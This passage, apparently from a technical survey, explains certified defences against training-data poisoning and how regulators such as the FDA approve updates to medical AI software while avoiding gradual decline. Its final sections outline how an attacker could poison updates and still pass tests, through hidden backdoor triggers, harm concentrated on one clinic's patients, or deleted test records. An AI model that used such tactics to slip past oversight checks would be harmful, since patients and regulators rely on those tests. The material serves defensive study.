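The first is that the loss is convex, which for a single weight means that the slope of the loss never falls as the weight rises. Gradient descent moves a weight down in proportion to this slope. The slope is at least as large in the run with the higher weight, so the shared examples either narrow the gap between the two weights or leave it unchanged.

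The second is a small step size, because a very large step could move the higher weight far below the lower one. For this loss, the two slopes differ by at most a quarter of the gap. A step size of 0.01 therefore closes at most 0.25% of the gap, and any step size up to 8 would be safe. The same argument works for any number of weights.

Neural networks don't have convex losses, so training on the shared examples can drive two runs apart. If these examples widened the gap by 1% per step, the limit on the gap after 1,000 steps would be about 419 instead of 0.2.

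### A penalty that caps the difference

Without further protection, the limit for logistic regression keeps growing as long as the model keeps learning. An L2 penalty stops this by pulling all the weights towards zero. With a strength of 0.1, it adds 0.05‖w‖² to the loss. Each step then multiplies the existing gap by at most 1 − 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.999, and the attacker adds up to 0.0002. The gap can't grow any further once the two effects balance:

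0.001 × gap = 0.0002, so gap = 0.2

In general, the cap is twice the attacker's share of each batch divided by the strength of the penalty, and it does not depend on the step size. With a penalty strength of 0.1, an attacker who controls 5% of each batch could move the weights by up to 1.0, however long the attack lasted. As with the centroid detector, the attacker's share of the data matters more than the length of the attack.

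The cap also protects individual predictions. No input is longer than 1, so moving the weights by 0.2 changes any score by at most 0.2. Every input that the honest model scores above 0.2 or below −0.2 therefore keeps its label. A score of 0.2 corresponds to a probability of 55%, so this covers all but the closest decisions. Without the penalty, the limit after 10,000 steps would protect only predictions that the honest model made with a probability of at least 88%.

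The owner doesn't have the honest model, but can use the limit to work out the range its score must fall in from the deployed model's score. If the deployed model gives an input a score of 0.3, the honest model would have given it at least 0.1 and therefore the same label.

The penalty shrinks all the scores, and a fully trained honest model with this penalty can't give any input a score above about 3.7. Some inputs that would otherwise have been far from the boundary will end up close to it.

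### An attacker who watches the model learn

The limit of 0.0002 per step holds whatever the attacker sends, even if they look at the current weights before choosing each example. Many earlier certificates hold only if the attacker prepares all the poisoned data before training begins. That assumption is hard to justify for a chatbot that keeps learning from its users, because an attacker can see how the model responds and change tactics.

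*Keeping up with dynamic attackers*, by Bose, Lessard and colleagues, gives a general way to calculate certificates for this situation. The learner receives one example at a time and updates its parameters by a fixed rule. With probability ε, the attacker supplies the example, choosing it from a permitted set after seeing everything the model has done so far. Otherwise, the example comes from an unchanging distribution of honest data. The attacker aims to maximize the model's average loss over an unlimited run.

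Nobody could check every strategy, so the certificate uses a mathematical shortcut. Choose any bounded function h that gives a number to each possible set of parameters θ. The attacker's long-run average loss can't exceed the largest value of

loss(θ) + expected h(next θ) − h(θ)

over all possible parameters and all permitted poison. To see why, add up this expression over many steps. Each h(next θ) cancels the h(θ) of the following step, which leaves only the first and last values of h. Divided by the number of steps, their difference shrinks to nothing. What remains is the average loss, and an average can't be larger than its largest possible term.

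For example, suppose a machine normally runs at 50 degrees, and the learner moves its estimate a tenth of the way towards each new reading. An attacker supplies 5% of the readings, each at most 20 degrees from the truth. Let d be the height of the estimate above 50, and count d itself as the loss. Choose h = 10d. If the attacker's next reading would be a degrees too high, the expression becomes

d + (9d + 0.05a) − 10d = 0.05a

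which is at most 1 degree. No strategy can raise the average estimate by more than that, and an attacker who always reports 70 degrees achieves it exactly.

A poor choice of h still gives a valid limit, but the limit may be too loose to be useful. For estimating averages and for linear classifiers, Bose and colleagues restricted h to quadratic functions, which let a computer search for the best one.

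### Choosing a learning rule by its certificate

An owner can calculate the certificate for several versions of a learning rule before deploying any of them. Bose and colleagues choose the settings that minimise

ordinary loss + κ × certified worst loss

where κ sets how much the owner is willing to sacrifice for protection. The owner of an online learner doesn't yet have the data it will see, so they average this over similar datasets. To prepare a classifier that tells the digit 1 from 7, for instance, the researchers used other pairs, such as 4 and 9 or 5 and 8.

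The researchers tested linear classifiers on handwritten digits, pictures of clothing and small photographs, with each image reduced to 30 numbers. The attacker controlled between 1% and 5% of the examples. The researchers tried 25 combinations of step size and L2 penalty, then attacked the chosen learners in three ways: flipping labels, taking one large step towards the most harmful example, and taking many small steps. The loss always stayed below the certified limit. They also trained a simple reward model on HelpSteer, a collection of ratings of chatbot replies. Badly chosen settings made the certified limit worse there, and the attacks also did more damage.

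The certificate for a classifier limits its hinge loss, which is the larger of 1 − y(w·x) and zero. Every wrong answer has a loss of at least 1, so a certified loss of 0.3 means that at most 30% of answers are wrong on average. A certified loss above 1 does not limit the error rate.

The researchers reported that, when estimating an average in 20 dimensions, adding random noise to each update as a defence made errors under attack much smaller. This is puzzling because the update is linear and the loss is the squared error, so noise that averages to zero can only increase the damage the best possible attacker can do. The improvement may depend on the particular attack they simulated.

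A model could also be badly wrong for a whole day and still stay within its certified average over an unlimited run. The logistic regression limit is stricter in this respect because it holds after every step.

### Tracking a range for every weight

*Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training* (Sosnin, Müller and colleagues, 2024) extended certificates to neural networks trained with ordinary gradient-based methods. Its method, Abstract Gradient Training, tracks the lowest and highest possible values of every weight, which are equal at the start. For each batch, it computes the range of gradients that each example could produce with any weights inside the current ranges. It then adds the largest effect that n poisoned examples could have and widens the ranges to cover every possible update.

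If the attacker can replace examples completely, the learner must also clip each entry of a gradient at a fixed size, because otherwise a single extreme example could move the weights by any amount. In the logistic regression example, limiting the length of the inputs prevented this.

After training, the program calculates the range of scores that the final weights could give an input. If the lowest possible score for the predicted class is higher than the highest possible score for every other class, no permitted attack could have changed the answer.

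In one test, Sosnin and colleagues updated a classifier of retinal scans to recognise drusen, deposits that were not in its original training data. Each batch contained 6,000 scans, half of them showing drusen. The certified accuracy stayed above the original model's accuracy until the attacker could mislabel about 600 scans per batch, or 20% of the drusen scans. The guarantee is useful, but the researchers retrained only the network's last layer. They also retrained only the final layers of a network that predicts steering angles, using a video with difficult lighting.

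### Why the ranges become too wide

Interval calculations do not track how quantities depend on each other. Suppose a single weight w lies between 0.9 and 1.1, and the learner trains on an unpoisoned example with loss ½(w − 1)² and a step size of 0.1. The true update is 0.9w + 0.1, which narrows the range to between 0.91 and 1.09. The interval method bounds the gradient separately, between −0.1 and 0.1, then combines the lowest weight with the highest gradient and the highest weight with the lowest gradient, which widens the range to between 0.89 and 1.11.

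A clean example has therefore widened the calculated range when it should have narrowed it. After 50 such steps, the calculated range is about 23 wide, while the true range is about 0.001 wide. Long training loosens the certificate even if the attacker does nothing more.

The method also picks the worst n examples separately for each weight, although a real attacker has to use the same n examples for all of them. Depth loosens the bounds further because a deep network multiplies weights from many layers. The product of ten weights, each between 0.9 and 1.1, can be anything from 0.35 to 2.59. Sosnin and colleagues note that their bounds tend to weaken exponentially with depth, and that useful guarantees often require larger batches or fewer passes through the data than usual.

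Later work measured how much precision the shortcut loses. Sosnin, Wicker and colleagues (2025), in *Abstract Gradient Training*, trained a classifier with only 10 parameters on 128 examples, one of which might have a flipped label. They compared the interval method with an exact description of the whole training run, which a program for solving optimisation problems then searched:

| Method | Total width of the 10 ranges | Time |
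|---|---|---|
| Intervals | 339.7 | 2.2 seconds |
| Exact description of all 14 batches | 15.3 | 54 minutes |

The interval method's ranges were 22 times too wide after just 14 batches. The exact ranges were as narrow as possible, because the researchers found a label flip to reach each endpoint.

*Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (Sosnin, Knapp and colleagues, 2026) puts the test examples into the same calculation. Solving it gives the most damaging attack and proof that no permitted attack is worse. On a set of 100 training examples, however, the solver finished within an hour only if the attacker flipped fewer than six labels. In every setting tested, the older interval methods gave a correct but useless guarantee of at least 0% accuracy, partly because the datasets were so small.

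An owner who can change the training procedure may get stronger guarantees by having many models vote. Deep Partition Aggregation divides the data into separate parts, trains a model on each and takes the most common answer. One flipped label can affect only one model. If the winning answer leads by 101 votes, 50 flipped labels can't overturn it, because each can move at most one vote from the winner to its rival. On handwritten digits, an ensemble of 3,000 models always certified at least as much accuracy as the interval method. It took about 20 hours to train, compared with a few seconds for the interval method, and an incremental learner would have to keep all 3,000 models up to date.

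*Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (2026) presents the first certificates for text generated by language models, including an agent's choices when it calls software tools.

### Attackers who break the assumptions

A certificate gives no protection against an attacker who violates its assumptions. The cap of 0.2 for logistic regression assumes one false example per batch, but someone with 20 accounts may be able to supply 20. The cap also assumes that the attacker can't change the weights directly, for example by flipping bits in memory.

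A less obvious assumption of the certificates based on Abstract Gradient Training is that the honest and poisoned runs process their examples in the same order. The two runs of logistic regression must also do this. If the attacker inserts an extra example at the start of a stream instead of replacing one, every later example moves back one place, so each batch of 100 gains one example from the batch before and loses one to the batch after. That single insertion uses up the allowance of one changed example per batch. To avoid this, the owner can assign examples to batches by time or source rather than by count.

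The honest examples also have to be the same in both runs. This condition fails if the model influences the data it later learns from. For example, the centroid detector starts to reject honest data once an attacker has moved it far enough, and a chatbot's answers affect what its users write next. In these cases a small change in the weights can alter many later examples, so adding 0.0002 per step no longer gives a valid limit.

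### When honest data move the model

Even if all the assumptions hold, the certificate limits how far the deployed model can be from the model that honest data would have produced, not how far it can be from the baseline. Suppose the owner of the logistic regression model approved a baseline in January, and by June the deployed weights are 2.0 away from it. With the cap of 0.2, honest data alone would have moved the weights by between 1.8 and 2.2.

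This helps with Hu and Duan's attribution dilemma, because an owner who trusts the assumptions knows that an attacker can't have caused most of the movement. But the owner still doesn't know whether the movement improved the model. Honest users' clicks helped make GPT-4o flatter people, and a perfect certificate against false clicks would not have prevented that.

### A fixed limit around the baseline

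The owner can directly limit how far the model moves from the baseline. After every update to the logistic regression model, a program measures the distance between the current weights and the January baseline. If it is more than 0.2, the program moves the weights back to the nearest point within the limit. Any input that the baseline scored above 0.2 or below −0.2 will then keep its label, even if an attacker supplies all the training data.

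The same limit works against direct tampering, because the check doesn't depend on how the weights changed. Like a runtime checksum, the check has to cover the weights in memory and be out of the attacker's reach.

The program doesn't distinguish useful learning from an attack, so it limits both. If training on honest data would move the weights 2.0 from the baseline, the program stops them at 0.2. A poisoning certificate with the same cap would have allowed the full move.

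Such a limit makes little sense for a neural network, because parameter distance is a poor guide to behaviour. In *Provably Safe Model Updates*, Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues (2025) start from a behavioural requirement set by the owner, such as at least 90% accuracy on the original task. A program then searches for a large box around the baseline, with a separate range for each weight, in which every model meets the requirement. After any later update, the owner moves each weight outside its range back to the nearest end. The guarantee holds whatever data or training method produced the update.

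Certified accuracy measured on a sample is only an estimate of certified accuracy for the whole population. With 1,000 fresh test examples, the owner has to subtract about 3.9 percentage points to get a lower bound that holds with 95% confidence. With 10,000 examples, the correction is about 1.2 points.

The program checks the box with interval calculations, so it has the same trouble with deep networks. A small range in an early layer can produce a very wide range of outputs. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues warn that the early layers may be effectively frozen, leaving only the last layers free to learn. A larger box isn't always more useful. In one of their searches, the boxes that allowed the best learning on the next task appeared early, and the program later enlarged the box mainly by giving more room to weights that hardly affected the answers.

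If the owner adds a new box for each task, the model has to stay inside all of them at once, which leaves less room to learn. In tests on handwritten digits, the method limited forgetting about as well as established methods and also guaranteed a minimum accuracy. But in the two harder versions of the test, average accuracy fell as the number of tasks grew. Keeping some old examples helped considerably, because the program could then search for one box that suited all the tasks.

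*SafeAdapt* (2026) uses the same idea for reinforcement learning, where a model learns by trial and error which actions to take. It looks for the largest box around an existing model in which every version chooses safe actions in a given set of situations.

The owner's requirement determines what an attacker can still do inside the box. A requirement of 90% average accuracy allows the model to be wrong about one input in ten, and an attacker can choose which ones. The attacker can also plant a backdoor if no test input contains its trigger. To rule that out, the requirement would have to cover every input with a possible trigger, which would make the box even smaller.

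## Approving medical software updates without slow decline

Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues guarantee a model's behaviour by restricting its weights to boxes. Medical regulators usually judge a new version by its measured performance on patients instead. This test works for any kind of model and doesn't limit how far the weights can move, but someone has to decide which earlier version the new one must match.

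Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019), in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, compared rules that approve or reject updates automatically. One of their examples is ContaCT, which looks for blocked arteries in brain scans and alerts a specialist if it suspects one. In its manufacturer's testing, ContaCT flagged 87% of patients with a blockage (its sensitivity) and correctly left alone 89% of patients without one (its specificity). If the manufacturer later trains ContaCT on more scans, a regulator needs a way to decide whether the new version is good enough.

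### How small losses add up

Feng and colleagues define an update as acceptable if it is better than a reference version on at least one measure and not worse by more than a fixed margin on any other. In their simulations, this non-inferiority margin was 5 percentage points. Without a margin, a tiny loss of specificity would rule out an update that found many more blockages.

But the margin also allows a slow decline if the reference is always the latest version. Suppose the software starts at 80% on both measures. Each update loses 2.5 points on one measure and gains 1.25 on the other, and the two measures take turns:

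| Version | Sensitivity | Specificity | Compared with the previous version | Compared with the original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 80% | 80% | – | – |
| 1 | 77.5% | 81.25% | acceptable | acceptable |
| 2 | 78.75% | 78.75% | acceptable | worse on both |
| 3 | 76.25% | 80% | acceptable | better on neither |
| 4 | 77.5% | 77.5% | acceptable | worse on both |
| 20 | 67.5% | 67.5% | acceptable | worse on both |

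Every pair of updates lowers both measures by 1.25 points, so 20 updates lower them by 12.5 points. Drug researchers call this kind of gradual decline bio-creep. It can happen when each new drug only has to be nearly as good as the one before.

The decline can happen without anyone intending it. A manufacturer might use fewer inputs to make the software cheaper or easier to explain, or might repeatedly overfit its training data. Some changes have worse motives, and Feng and colleagues note that companies have modified products to make it harder for competitors to compare against them. They consider the risk greater for software than for drugs because software updates are quick and easy to release.

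### Which version to compare with

Feng and colleagues simulated several approval policies, running each simulation 50 times. The simplest rejected every update to the original model. Two others tested each update at the usual 5% significance level, one against the latest approved version and the other against the original. A stricter policy required each update to be acceptable compared with every version approved so far.

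In the first simulation, the developer proposed the slowly declining updates described above, one at each of 200 time points. In the second, the proposals improved for 15 time points and then alternated between ten of decline and ten of improvement. These are the average results:

| Policy | Slow decline: updates approved | Final specificity / sensitivity | Rise and fall: updates approved | Final specificity / sensitivity |
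|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeze the model | 0 | 78.7% / 78.8% | 0 | 69.7% / 69.7% |
| Test against the latest version | 8.9 | 71.9% / 71.5% | 2.7 | 80.1% / 80.1% |
| Test against the original | 1.2 | 77.8% / 77.9% | 42.4 | 74.9% / 74.9% |
| Test against all approved versions | 1.0 | 78.1% / 77.8% | 1.9 | 79.9% / 79.9% |
| Approve everything | – | – | 98 | 71.2% / 71.1% |

In the first simulation, each measure fell by about 7 points when updates were tested against the latest version. The loss was smaller than 12.5 points because the policy approved only about nine updates. It probably approved so few because it takes many patients to show that a gain of 1.25 points is real. The tests slowed the decline but did not stop it. Feng and colleagues left out this simulation's results for approving every update, because the software always ended up no better than guessing.

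Testing against the original almost stopped the slow decline, but it was a poor policy once the software had improved. Suppose the original has 70% sensitivity and 70% specificity, and the current version has 80% of each. An update with 66% sensitivity and 71% specificity is acceptable compared with the original, because it loses 4 points of sensitivity and gains 1 of specificity. But replacing the current version with it would lower sensitivity by 14 points and specificity by 9. In the second simulation, this policy approved 42 updates and, averaged over the whole run, performed only slightly better than approving everything.

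Only the policy of testing against all approved versions did well in both simulations. Those versions include the original, which prevents a slow decline from the starting point, and the best so far, which protects later improvements. The manufacturer has to keep every approved version working so that it can run them all on the same patients.

### Limiting mistakes over many tests

Even with the right reference, a test at the 5% level approves an unacceptable update by chance up to 5% of the time. If a manufacturer proposes 40 unacceptable updates and the tests are independent, the chance of approving at least one could be as high as 87%.

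Feng and colleagues' stricter policy, aACP-BAC, therefore sets a budget for bad approvals. BAC stands for "bad approval count", and an approval counts as bad if the new version is unacceptable compared with any version approved earlier. In the simulations, the expected number of bad approvals in any window of about 15 time points could not exceed 0.2. The policy gives each proposal its own significance level, α, and keeps the total within the budget:

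expected bad approvals ≤ α₁ + α₂ + … ≤ 0.2

The expected number of mistakes is the sum of each test's probability of a mistake, so this limit holds even if the tests are not independent. If the policy divides the budget evenly, it tests each proposal at a level of just over 1% instead of 5%. When a test drops out of the window, its share of the budget becomes available again.

One proposal may need many comparisons, but each can use the full level α instead of a share of it. The policy compares the proposal with the oldest approved version first and moves on to the next only if it passes. To be approved, a bad update must pass at least one comparison with a version against which it is unacceptable. Its chance of passing the first such comparison is at most α, so its chance of approval is also at most α.

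The manufacturer may also have to wait for enough patients. The policy tests a proposal several times as data arrive and divides that proposal's significance level among the tests, because repeatedly testing the same data at the full level would produce extra false approvals. If the policy approves another version while the proposal is waiting, it adds that version to the list of comparisons.

The guarantee also depends on testing the proposed version only on data collected after the manufacturer has finalized it. A developer who has already seen the test patients' data can adjust the model to do well on those patients in particular.

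In the slow-decline simulation, testing against the latest version produced up to 1.18 expected bad approvals in a window, while aACP-BAC produced none. But the budget keeps renewing, so the guarantee is not permanent. Over 200 time points, the budget would allow more than two bad approvals on average. A single budget for all time would eventually leave too little for any new test. Feng and colleagues suggest that human experts could do a full review every couple of years, with the automatic policy handling updates in between.

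They also tested a more generous policy, aACP-BABR, which enlarges the budget when the software clearly improves. A version becomes a new benchmark if tests show it is better than the previous benchmark. With three new benchmarks in a window, the budget is 0.2 × (1 + 3) = 0.8. The policy doesn't enlarge the budget for approvals alone, because a manufacturer could collect approvals by alternating between two versions that are each acceptable compared with the other.

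### What caution costs

Strict tests also delay good updates. In two further simulations, the proposals usually improved. In one, the developer kept retraining the same kind of model on a growing set of patients. In the other, each proposal was 4 points better than the current version on both measures. These are the averages over each whole run, so they include the time patients spent waiting for a better version:

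| Policy | Growing data: specificity / sensitivity | Large improvements: specificity / sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| Freeze the model | 68.8% / 57.4% | 68.2% / 68.2% |
| aACP-BAC | 85.8% / 82.5% | 75.3% / 75.3% |
| aACP-BABR | 85.8% / 82.5% | 75.7% / 75.7% |
| Test against the latest version | 87.9% / 84.0% | 77.0% / 77.1% |
| Test against the original | 88.4% / 84.5% | 77.8% / 77.9% |
| Approve everything | 92.8% / 92.2% | 79.0% / 79.0% |

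Feng and colleagues conclude that their policies control bio-creep without substantially reducing the approval of good updates. That is fair if the alternative is an ordinary test at the 5% level, which did better by about 2 points. But while the data were growing, average sensitivity was almost 10 points lower under aACP-BAC than under a policy of approving everything. Every policy except freezing reached about the same final performance, so the loss came from waiting to approve updates.

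The wait may be much longer for some products. Feng and colleagues describe a blood test for cancer, still in development, whose predictions the company checks against doctors' diagnoses over the following 30 months. A policy that needs several rounds of such data could take years to approve one improvement.

### When the patients change

All these guarantees assume that the patient population stays much the same. In a final simulation, each version's performance rose and fell in cycles. The proposed versions were worse than the current one on average, but their cycles had different timing, so they looked better at times. aACP-BAC approved some of them and ended the run at 63% on both measures, compared with 77% for the frozen model. Over the whole run, the gap averaged about 2.5 points.

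Freezing the model isn't safe either. In *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings*, Feng (2020) trained a model to predict deaths among intensive care patients at a Boston hospital and left it unchanged. Over ten years, its average loss rose from 0.08 to 0.10. A frozen model that predicted star ratings from Yelp reviews got worse faster, as its average error rose from 0.85 to 1.15 stars.

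Feng's solution lets the software abstain, for example by referring a patient to a doctor. Each abstention has a fixed cost, δ. The method, called L2A for "learning to approve", runs several approval policies side by side. One is cautious, another approves everything, and one always abstains. All start with equal weight, and after each batch of patients the method updates their weights:

new weight = old weight × e^(−λ × loss), rescaled so that the weights add up to 1

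Here λ controls how quickly the method reacts. With λ = 1.6, about the value in Feng's simulations, two policies with losses of 0.1 and 0.3 would go from equal weights to 58% and 42% after one batch. After ten such batches, the better policy would have 96%. If every policy that makes predictions has a loss above δ, weight shifts towards abstaining.

This guarantees that the expected average loss won't exceed δ plus a chosen margin, which was 60% of δ in the simulations. The patients can change over time, but the guarantee assumes a limit on how much any version's loss can rise from recent batches to the next one, and the owner has to know that limit in advance. The method also needs representative patients and correct diagnoses in every batch.

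In the simulations, a version of L2A with 12 policies matched or beat the best of four fixed policies, whether the population was stable or changing. It did well on the real data but wasn't the best. For the hospital patients, approving every update gave an average loss of 0.075, while L2A and repeated testing both stayed around 0.08. On the Yelp reviews, L2A did almost as well as repeated testing. An owner wouldn't know beforehand which simple policy would do best, so slightly worse performance may be worth accepting for the guarantee.

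Feng notes that the hospital had randomly shifted its patients' dates within a year to protect their privacy, which probably hid some of the changes. The method is also awkward to audit, because it may combine the predictions of several versions and abstain at random. To know which version had assessed a patient, a doctor might have to record a whole set of weights.

### Change control plans in the United States

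The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) traditionally evaluates a medical device at one point in time and expects it to stay largely the same. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* explains that a manufacturer generally has to make a new submission to change a device already on the market. In 2019 the FDA proposed an alternative, the predetermined change control plan, in which the manufacturer describes future changes and the FDA reviews them together with the device. Congress put these plans into law in December 2022.

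The current guidance, FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), dates from August 2025. It recommends that a plan describe the changes, the methods for making and testing them, and their likely effects. The December 2024 edition, FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), explains what each part should contain:

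- The description of modifications lists each planned change, the reason for it and the performance the manufacturer expects. It also gives the expected frequency of updates and says whether every device will receive the same update.
- The modification protocol covers data collection, retraining, testing and release. It sets the pass mark for each change in advance. If an update fails and the manufacturer can't resolve the failure, it must record the result and not release the update.
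- The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of each change, how the changes affect one another, and their combined effect.

A plan can cover retraining on new data, compatibility with another make of scanner, or better performance for a particular group of patients. FDA wants a limited number of specific changes that the manufacturer can test. The device must also keep its intended use.

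FDA gives the example of software that sounds an alarm when an intensive care patient becomes unstable. Under the plan, the manufacturer can retrain the model to reduce false alarms without a new submission, provided that its sensitivity stays within a set margin of the original's. In a second scenario, the retrained model can also predict instability before it begins. The manufacturer would need a new submission before advertising that ability, because the plan included no way to test it.

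The guidance isn't binding, so a manufacturer can propose another approach. But once FDA has authorised a plan, the manufacturer has to follow it. Selling a device that departs from its plan can be illegal, and FDA can take action, including seizing the device.

### Automatic updates and FDA's choice of reference

The guidance also covers software that installs its own updates without human review. FDA says it will consider plans for such updates, though they add complexity. It suggests that manufacturers set clear boundaries on what automatic updates can change and discuss them with the agency before applying. For an incremental learner, a boundary might be a limit on how much sensitivity can fall before the software stops updating and returns to an earlier version. FDA asks whether the manufacturer has a plan for returning to an earlier version.

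The guidance recommends testing each new version against both the original and the last modified version, which protects against bio-creep better than either of the simple policies in Feng and colleagues' simulations. In the first example, this would stop the decline from 80% at the second update.

Comparing each update with both the previous version and the original can still miss a decline that begins after the software has improved. Suppose the original had 70% sensitivity and 70% specificity, and good updates have raised both to 80%. The manufacturer then releases the same alternating updates as before. Each is acceptable compared with the previous version, and the first 15 are also acceptable compared with the original. By then, sensitivity has fallen to 68.75% and specificity to 72.5%. Comparing each update with every approved version would have stopped the decline at the second update.

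A manufacturer can include that stronger comparison in its plan. FDA asks applicants how they will compare performance with "previously validated versions, including the original version", and how they will avoid bias if they use the same test data repeatedly. Under the guidance, the manufacturer proposes the margin, the statistical tests and any budget for repeated errors, so the protection against bio-creep depends on what FDA accepts in each case.

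Most makers of AI-enabled devices were not using change control plans, according to *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* from RAPS, a professional society for regulatory staff. The finding comes from a study by Patryk Dabek and colleagues, which covered 2023 to 2025 and described the low use as a "missed opportunity".

### The European Union's AI Act

The EU's AI Act has a similar provision for high-risk systems, which include AI medical devices that need an outside assessment before sale. A substantial modification normally requires a new assessment, but for a system that keeps learning, Article 43 exempts changes that the provider determined in advance and documented at the first assessment. A manufacturer may still need approval under the EU's Medical Device Regulation, which has its own rules on changes.

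Article 15 also requires developers of systems that keep learning to eliminate or reduce, as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs will affect the data the system later receives. For example, if software warns that a patient is about to deteriorate and prompt treatment prevents it, the record looks like a false alarm. A model that learns from many such records may stop giving warnings that work.

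The same article requires high-risk systems to resist attempts by unauthorised people to change their outputs or performance. Where appropriate, they must also have measures to prevent, detect and respond to poisoning of training data or pretrained components. These are legal duties, whereas FDA's guidance on change control plans mentions malicious data only in a question for applicants. But the article doesn't specify a test, a margin or a maximum share of poisoned data.

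These duties don't apply yet. An amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed the rules for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The later date applies to AI in products that EU safety legislation already covers, including medical devices.

### How an attacker could pass the tests

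Change control plans mainly let an honest manufacturer show that its updates work. Their performance tests also protect somewhat against tampering, because they measure an update's results, whatever caused the change. If poisoned training data reduced sensitivity by 10 points, the update would probably fail an untampered test on enough patients. Feng and colleagues' guarantees hold even if the developer deliberately proposes bad versions. The guarantees fail if the chosen measures don't capture the harm or if the attacker can alter the test data.

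A backdoor is the clearest example of hidden harm, since the test patients are unlikely to include its trigger. An attacker can also concentrate the damage on a small group. Suppose 4% of the patients with a disease come from one clinic. If sensitivity there falls from 80% to zero, overall sensitivity drops by only 3.2 points, which is within a 5-point margin. The update could still pass if specificity had improved. FDA asks manufacturers to identify high-risk subgroups that need separate testing, which would reveal the attack if the clinic were one of them.

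Corrupting the test data can hide much broader harm. Suppose a manufacturer tests an update on 1,000 patients who have the disease. The old version detects 800 of them. The new one misses 80 of those 800 and detects none of the other 200, so sensitivity falls by 8 points. An attacker deletes 50 of the 80 patients from the data. The remaining records show 30 fewer detections among 950 patients, a drop of 3.2 points, so the update appears to be within the margin.

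The attacker might instead want to block improvements. False diagnoses can make a good update look worse than the current version. With L2A, the attacker could make every version look bad and push the method towards abstaining. Doctors would then have to handle many unnecessary referrals, and the guarantee on average loss would be based on false records.

FDA's recommendations on data make some of these attacks harder. Test data should be separate from training data and generally come from different sites. An attacker at one hospital would then struggle to both poison an update and hide the damage. FDA also asks what prevents unauthorised access to the data, including by someone who maliciously adds or deletes records. For software that learns after release, the answer has to cover the continuing supply of patient records, because the same hospitals may provide both the training data and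 the monitoring data.

### What cybersecurity rules add

Other rules address attackers more directly. Since March 2023, US law has required makers of medical devices that can connect to the internet to submit a plan for finding and fixing security flaws and a list of the device's software components. The guidance on change control plans refers manufacturers to FDA's *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices*, which recommends that devices verify the authenticity of software updates and keep security logs. In the EU, the Medical Device Regulation requires manufacturers to take account of information security when developing software and to set minimum protections against unauthorised access.

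These measures help mainly against direct tampering. A device that checks signatures can refuse a model file that an outsider has altered, and access controls make it harder to delete 50 patients from a database. But a false diagnosis entered from an authorised hospital account can pass both checks. In January 2025, the FDA published draft guidance on AI-enabled devices that lists data poisoning as a threat for manufacturers to consider, extending the security review from the software to the data.

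A manufacturer could combine the two kinds of rule by keeping a separate test set that the learning system and its usual data suppliers can't access. Independent clinicians would confirm the diagnoses, and the manufacturer would regularly add new patients to keep the set current. This would be expensive, particularly for diseases that take months to confirm, but an attacker would have to compromise a second group of people to hide a broad loss of accuracy.
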